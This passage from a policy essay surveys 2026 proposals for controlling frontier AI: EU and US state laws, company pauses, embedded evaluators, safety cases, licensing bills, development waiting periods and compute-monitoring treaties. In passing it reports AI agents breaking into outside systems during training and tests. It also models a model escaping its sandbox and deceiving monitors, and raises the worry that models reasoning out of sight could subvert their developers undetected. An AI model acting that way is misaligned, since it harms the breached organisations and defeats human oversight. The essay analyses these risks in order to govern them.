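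The problem could get worse if other companies go further than OpenAI has with Astra. Astra is a looped Transformer, a design that runs information through the same parts of the network repeatedly and can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts told Fortune, in *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent it sets. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping AI reasoning readable.

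### Whether rules can keep up

Even when an accident gives a clear warning, the response can take years. In July 2026, NHTSA described its planned standards for driverless cars' behaviour, which it aimed to finish by the end of the presidential term in January 2029, about 30 months later. Claims Journal reports that the agency first plans to ask the public and the industry for comments, and wants tests objective enough for a manufacturer to know "with certainty" whether its car passes. These steps are sensible but take time, and the process can also fail. In June 2026, NHTSA withdrew a voluntary programme about 17 months after proposing it.

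AI can change a lot in 30 months. One common measure is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes about half the time. Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that this length was doubling roughly every four months. If that continued until January 2029, there would be 7.5 doublings:

2^(30 ÷ 4) = 2^7.5 ≈ 180

After 30 months, a system that could manage a one-hour task at the start could manage one of 180 hours, or about four and a half working weeks. This is an illustration, not a forecast, and the result depends heavily on the doubling time. The alignment researcher in the online discussion assumes that task length quadruples each year, which would make it 32 times as long over the same period. If it doubled each year, it would be less than six times as long.

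Success at longer tasks also doesn't directly make models more dangerous or more widely used. A model that fails half the time isn't ready to run a hospital ward. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that tests favour work that is easy to mark, and that reliability in the real world improves much more slowly. Driverless cars took over two decades to develop because developers couldn't safely let them learn from millions of crashes. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. These figures are now two years old and are weak evidence of AI companies' own use of their models, which doesn't have to wait for customers to adopt them.

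The comparison is also a bit unfair to NHTSA, whose rules cover cars, not general-purpose AI. It applies more directly to laws for AI agents, such as the one Australia plans to introduce in 2027. Incident reports can move much faster than laws. News of the Medicare breach took about 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. Task length would have grown by about 70% in that time if it doubled every four months. That was still far too slow for the people whose system the agent had entered, but a regulator that received such reports could learn about a new kind of failure while the models that caused it were still in use.

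## What would stronger control of advanced AI add?

Faster incident reports would not close the biggest gap of 2026, which was that most AI rules apply only once a product goes on sale. The agents that broke into other organisations' systems that year were still in training or tests. Proposals for stronger control would apply earlier, and they range from a published safety plan to a worldwide ban on training the most capable models. The weaker measures already exist, but they mostly let developers decide whether their own models are safe. Under the stronger ones, somebody else would decide, and they would need a way to measure danger, which nobody has yet worked out.

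### Regulating the developer instead of the use

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules depend on what a system is for. But a general-purpose model can do thousands of tasks, and the dangerous one may be one its developer didn't intend, as in the Medicare breach.

The alternative is to regulate any company that trains a sufficiently powerful model, whatever the model is for. Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so these laws mostly rely on the amount of computation used to train it. The threshold is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in California. A company can estimate this figure before training begins, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the model will be.

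### Duties already in law

The EU has the strongest powers in force. It presumes that a model above its threshold poses a "systemic risk". The developer must test the model, assess and reduce the most serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can examine a model itself, fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, and require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

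Developers can show that they comply with EU rules by following a code of practice, which calls for a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. OpenAI took 29 days after documenting the Medicare breach to tell Australia about it. But the EU rules apply to models on the European market, so they may not cover an experimental model that a company uses only internally.

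California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of that gap. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Californian and European rules, covers the company's released models and "in some cases" internal ones that might get around human oversight. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold for large developers.

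New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It borrows much of California's law but gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, instead of California's usual 15 days. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. An audit could be very useful if the auditors try to break the safeguards, but much less useful if they only check that the documents exist, which is more or less what Knight Capital's compliance staff did.

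The main objection to the state laws is that companies write the plans they must follow. A cautious developer that sets itself strict limits may be more likely to be fined than a careless one that promises very little. Supporters can reply that regulators don't yet know enough to write detailed limits, and that published plans at least let outsiders compare companies. That is a good argument for starting this way, but the public has to hope that companies won't weaken their plans when following them becomes expensive.

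### Promises that a company can withdraw

Anthropic weakened its plan in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge, made in 2023, to pause if its safeguards were inadequate for the models it was developing. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A pledge to pause matters most when pausing would make the company lose its position, and the new policy makes an exception for that situation.

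California's SB 53 wouldn't have prevented the change, because it lets a company revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that does this can drop a commitment without penalty, although the state can punish it for breaking one that is still in the framework.

Companies have still paused without a legal duty. In July 2026, OpenAI suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after it behaved in ways that earlier tests had missed, according to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). In August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well) for two weeks on models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI's largest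 planned run stayed on hold afterward. OpenAI later held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had prompted the delay. He argued that six weeks is "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic slowed down nine months after giving itself permission not to, so it did more than its policy required. That is reassuring about its present managers, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do under more pressure.

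OpenAI has since promised to "slow or stop" systems it can't sufficiently safeguard, if going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk (OpenAI). Anthropic withdrew a similar promise, and OpenAI could withdraw this one just as easily.

These pauses apply to models still in training, which ordinary oversight, such as a recall, mostly can't reach. But the company decides when to pause and when to resume, and outsiders can hardly check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training start. It concedes that the schedule probably did move, since Anthropic's share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, also disclosed a delay of more than a month. Anthropic still released new products on schedule that autumn, so the delay may have done it little harm in the short term.

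Outside evaluators working inside the companies could make such claims easier to check. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will get access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. They can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI attests to it or they can establish it independently.

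OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators access like an employee's. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the November agreements are valuable but fall short of this. They also don't settle what happens if an evaluator finds something urgent. A report published four months later wouldn't have helped Hugging Face. If evaluators were required to warn the government, the authorities could learn of a breach sooner after a company discovers it, but an evaluator might not notice the breach any earlier than the company, which had billions of runs to search.

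OpenAI and Anthropic have also discussed testing each other's models for weaknesses. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that the agreement would be legally binding but cover only commercially available models. A rival might be very good at finding faults, but it wouldn't test the unreleased models involved in the 2026 breaches.

The White House accord of 29 September brought more companies into a similar arrangement. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) explains that the accord calls for internal and external auditors to assess safety, but is voluntary. A company that ignored its auditors would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but Anthropic's February decision suggests that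 these risks won't always be enough to deter a company.

### Permission before training or release

The next step is to block work until somebody has approved the evidence that it is safe. That evidence could be a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes using safety cases in decisions about developing a system as well as deploying it.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documentation should cover how they train the model to behave, contain it, and monitor it. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict (*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*).

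Under the guidelines, a second team member writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument. Senior leaders in research and safety then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. These details come from 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The veto is better than letting the manager most eager to proceed decide, but everyone who holds one works for OpenAI. The guidelines also covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*).

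By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. It had also concluded that frontier models should train without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This rule could have prevented the Medicare breach by keeping the agent from reaching the portal.

The strength of a safety case depends on how well its claims support one another. Apollo's work at OpenAI is organised around four claims: training didn't reward the model for subverting its developers, demanding tests don't provoke it to do so, it hasn't tried to during internal use, and its reasoning would reveal any attempt. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a model that can hide its reasoning could have tried to subvert its developers without anyone noticing.

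Calculations that combine several safeguards have a similar weakness. Suppose a model tries to escape in one training run in 1,000, its sandbox (the sealed environment it runs in) fails to hold it one time in 100, and a monitor misses one escape in 100. If the two safeguards fail independently, an unnoticed escape happens in one run in 10 million:

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

But the skill that gets a model out of the sandbox might also help it deceive the monitor. If every model that escapes the sandbox also deceives the monitor, the rate of unnoticed escapes rises to one in 100,000 runs. Over a billion runs, that would mean 10,000 unnoticed escapes instead of 100.

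Aircraft certification deals with the same problem and is the usual model for stronger AI rules. In the United States, a manufacturer must satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a design is safe before airlines can fly it, and significant changes need approval too. A failure that would destroy the aircraft must be extremely improbable, usually taken to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. Test flights can't cover that many hours, so engineers calculate the rate from the known failure rates of parts and from backup systems that don't share the same weaknesses. AI developers have no comparable failure rates for the parts of a model, and a backup monitor built on a similar model may well share its faults.

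Certification can also fail if the authority depends too much on the company it certifies. The FAA left much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees, and didn't fully understand a new flight-control feature that relied on a single sensor. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An AI regulator would have even more trouble hiring experts, since the companies it regulates employ most of them and pay far more.

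Congress can choose from several versions of an approval system. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the largest models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before release, and would fine those that didn't at least $1 million a day. As introduced, the bill would block a company that refused to take part but wouldn't set a score that the model has to reach, so it is not quite a licence.

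A proposal by Representative Pramila Jayapal is closer to bank licensing. AI companies worth at least $1 billion would need a charter from Congress, smaller ones would need one from a new authority, and high-risk systems would have to demonstrate their safety in isolated government facilities. Executives would also have to certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Knight's chief executive signed an incorrect certificate without noticing the error, so certification would work only if somebody tested the claims. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework, which isn't yet a bill, doesn't define "AI company".

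Anthropic's draft bill would give the government much less power. It could block a model only if there was a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could seek a block, and it would have to persuade a federal judge, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

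The most important difference between Anthropic's draft bill and aircraft certification is who bears the burden of proof. A new aircraft stays on the ground until its manufacturer shows that it is safe. The draft would let a company release a new AI model even when the evidence is unclear, because the government would have to show that the model is dangerous. If nobody fully understands a model's risks, this burden would often determine whether it is released.

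Amodei went further in an essay of 30 November, calling for authorities to be able to stop the training or use of a model above a certain capability if it didn't meet matching safety standards (Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026)). The government could then act on missing safeguards without having to predict a disaster. OpenAI had also asked Congress in September to require evaluations before release (Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026)).

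None of this is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, including one with outside audits and incident reports, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If Congress weakened the federal controls and kept the override, developers could have fewer duties than they do now.

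Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Overriding a veto would take up to 290 House votes, so a strong law would need Trump's agreement or dozens of Republican votes. Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan interest in AI legislation but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

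### Slowing or stopping development

Approval rules apply to one model at a time, so even if they work perfectly, regulators could fall further behind with each new model, particularly if AI does more of the work of building its successors. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

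In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work could keep up. His November essay proposes a rule that would put part of this into practice. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and a regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself.

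Suppose the first generation takes 120 days to build, and each new model helps cut the next one's build time by a third. Without a wait, five generations would take about 313 days, and the fifth would take only 24. With a 75-day wait after each of the first four, they would take about 613 days. More importantly, no later generation could arrive less than 75 days after the last, however fast the AI worked. Real projects overlap, so the effect would be smaller, but people would still get time to study each model before it helped to design another.

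The wait wouldn't cover safety research, and this exemption could become a loophole. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful and capable. In its trial, Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work. Evaluators with access to its records could check some of these decisions, but many would be doubtful.

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence (AI that is much more capable than people) may exceed human abilities. They argue that even a system that shared human aims could slip out of control if people could no longer understand what it was doing. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time their models were about to pass a set level of capability. The proposal doesn't settle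 who would enforce this.

Others want to ban superintelligence, at least for now. An October 2025 statement, whose signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, calls for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and strong public support for building it. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban.

A ban in one country would be of limited use if others carried on, so some supporters want a treaty. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted one in November 2025. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require any group of more than 16 advanced chips to be in a registered, internationally monitored facility. Unlike every other measure, it would forbid anyone to build a system whose first failure might be irreversible. But it would also forbid models much like those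 that companies already sell.

### How anyone would check

Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of specialised chips, which makes computation easier to police than software. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 of them could perform 10²⁶ operations in a month. Sixteen chips would need nearly 500 years to do the same, and about five years to reach even the draft treaty's much lower limit.

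A data centre with 100,000 chips is hard to hide, because it uses well over 100 megawatts of electricity and gives off nearly all of it as heat. Very few factories can make the chips, so governments could register each chip when it is made, track its sale, and compare the register with what inspectors find.

Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that each chip occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it is working on. The developer would keep a full record of its training. Inspectors would pick chips at random, ask the developer which part of the training produced each fingerprint, and repeat a short stretch of that part to see whether the fingerprint matches. If a company used 1% of its chips for a secret run, about 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one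 of those chips.

This calculation covers only chips that the inspectors know about. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and a major Nvidia customer, has faced allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China, according to Lau and colleagues. If governments can't reliably enforce today's export rules, their enforcement would have to improve considerably before anyone could trust a treaty. For Shavit's method to work, companies would also have to design and test changes to the chips, and inspectors would need a way to repeat the training without learning trade secrets.

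Even perfect records of computation would become less informative over time. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations would need only about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later:

10²⁶ ÷ 2^(36 ÷ 8) ≈ 4 × 10²⁴

A fixed limit would then allow much more capable models than intended, while one that kept falling would eventually apply to universities and small companies.

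OpenAI wants to measure capability more directly. Its preferred basis is perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower score is better. If a text has *N* pieces and the model gives the whole text a probability *P*, then:

perplexity = *P*^(−1/*N*)

The score depends on how the developer divides the text. Suppose two models give a page a probability of 10⁻¹²⁰. One divides it into 120 pieces and scores 10, while the other divides it into 150 and scores 6.3. The lower score looks much better, but both models predicted the page equally well. A standard could correct for this by counting characters instead of pieces, though companies would still have to agree on which texts to use and keep them out of training.

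InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The second weakness is more serious, since reasoning accounts for much of what makes recent models useful and dangerous. A regulator who relied on perplexity alone could miss a large increase in ability. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its own internal code.

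### The case against stronger control

The most sympathetic argument against slowing down AI is that people would die because of the delay. Amodei, who supports slowing down, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI would eventually cure a disease that kills a million people a year, delaying the cure by six weeks would lead to about 115,000 more deaths.

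The 115,000 deaths from the delay would be about one in 70,000 of the world's 8 billion people. On average, the delay would save more lives than were lost if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than one in 70,000. A ten-year ban would lead to 10 million deaths, so it would have to reduce that chance by more than one in 800. The comparison is crude, because a cure also has to go through trials that AI can't necessarily shorten, and there are other diseases. But it shows that the argument is much weaker against short delays than against a permanent ban. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe near zero would reasonably reject both.

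Opponents also worry that licensing could concentrate power. Large companies can afford lawyers and test facilities, so a licence requirement could protect them from smaller competitors. OpenAI itself argues that competition gives people a choice and helps keep power from becoming concentrated. Many proposals try to avoid this problem by exempting smaller companies. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's framework would apply to a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeded $1 billion.

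An exemption doesn't address the risk of giving the state too much power. A government that can block any model could use that power to punish a company it disliked, or to keep the best models for its army and police. Requiring the government to convince a judge, as Anthropic's bill does, would reduce the danger but also make it harder to act quickly. A treaty that moved all advanced chips into a few monitored facilities would give whoever ran them great influence. These risks remain even though, as supporters of stronger control can point out, an unregulated race might also leave one company or country far ahead of everyone else.

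Foreign competition is probably the most politically influential objection. Trump has resisted calls to slow American development because he thinks China would benefit. RedState's *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (2026) argues that the US government can regulate American companies but can't set China's rules. Amodei partly agrees. He considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

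Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait delayed each of two model generations a year by the full 90 days, an American company could lose up to six months a year to a rival that didn't wait. The loss would be smaller if Chinese developers learn partly by studying American models, since slower American progress would also give them less to copy. Export controls on chips could also preserve some of the lead.

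A lead is also worth little if a rival can steal the model. Anthropic delayed partly to protect its models from theft, so slowing down for security can preserve a lead. This reply works for a delay of a few months. For a longer one, I don't think there is a good answer short of an agreement with China that both sides can verify.

The last objection is that nobody can say exactly where the dangerous level begins. Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, but a court would have to decide whether a system that outperformed every mathematician but failed at ordinary office work counted as superintelligent. Computation and perplexity both give clear numbers, but those numbers don't measure how dangerous a system is.

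Laws often use imperfect lines, such as speed limits, and a bad line matters less when crossing it has mild consequences. If a company must write a report when a model passes 10²⁶ operations, and the model is harmless, the company wastes a few weeks of work, but the same mistake is serious if the penalty is prison or the loss of a business. Regulators could therefore use a rough measure to decide which models to examine, and require much stronger evidence before blocking one. This two-stage approach is harder to apply to a total ban, because its supporters want to stop a system before anyone has built it to examine.

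Some critics think that even the stronger company proposals are too weak. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi's response to Amodei's November essay, calls the standard that Anthropic wants others to copy "woefully inadequate". He thinks Amodei mostly asserts rather than argues that careful work can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If he is right, waiting periods and audits would make the companies look responsible while they continued to build something they couldn't control. The choice between pacing and a ban depends largely on whether developers can learn enough from weaker systems to control stronger ones, which is also the main dispute about warning signs.

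### Stronger control and ordinary oversight

| Measure | What triggers it | Who decides | What it adds to ordinary oversight | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary oversight** | Sale, use or an accident | Manufacturer, then regulator | – | Misses most training and tests, and can't undo an irreversible harm |
| **Frontier-developer laws** | Training computation, sometimes revenue | Mostly the developer; the Commission can restrict a model in the EU | Risk assessments and some information about internal use | Companies largely write their own plans |
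| **Voluntary pauses** | The company's own concerns | The company | Can stop a model during training | The company can resume, or drop the promise, at any time |
| **Outside evaluators** | An agreement with the company | The company decides what to do about the findings | Independent checks on unreleased models | Limited access, and usually no power to stop anything |
| **Safety cases at OpenAI** | The start or continuation of a training run | Senior staff, each with a veto | Evidence before the danger arises | Safeguards may fail together, and the reviewers work for the company |
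| **Government approval** | A large or high-risk model | A regulator, Congress or a judge, depending on the bill | Someone outside the company can refuse | No agreed pass mark, and a shortage of independent experts |
| **Waiting period** | A large rise in capability | The law, with extensions by a regulator | Time to study a model before it helps build the next | Safety research is hard to separate from other research |
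| **Treaty or ban** | Computation, chips or a definition of superintelligence | Governments together | Could prevent a first failure that nobody could reverse | Hidden chips, better algorithms, lost benefits and concentrated power |
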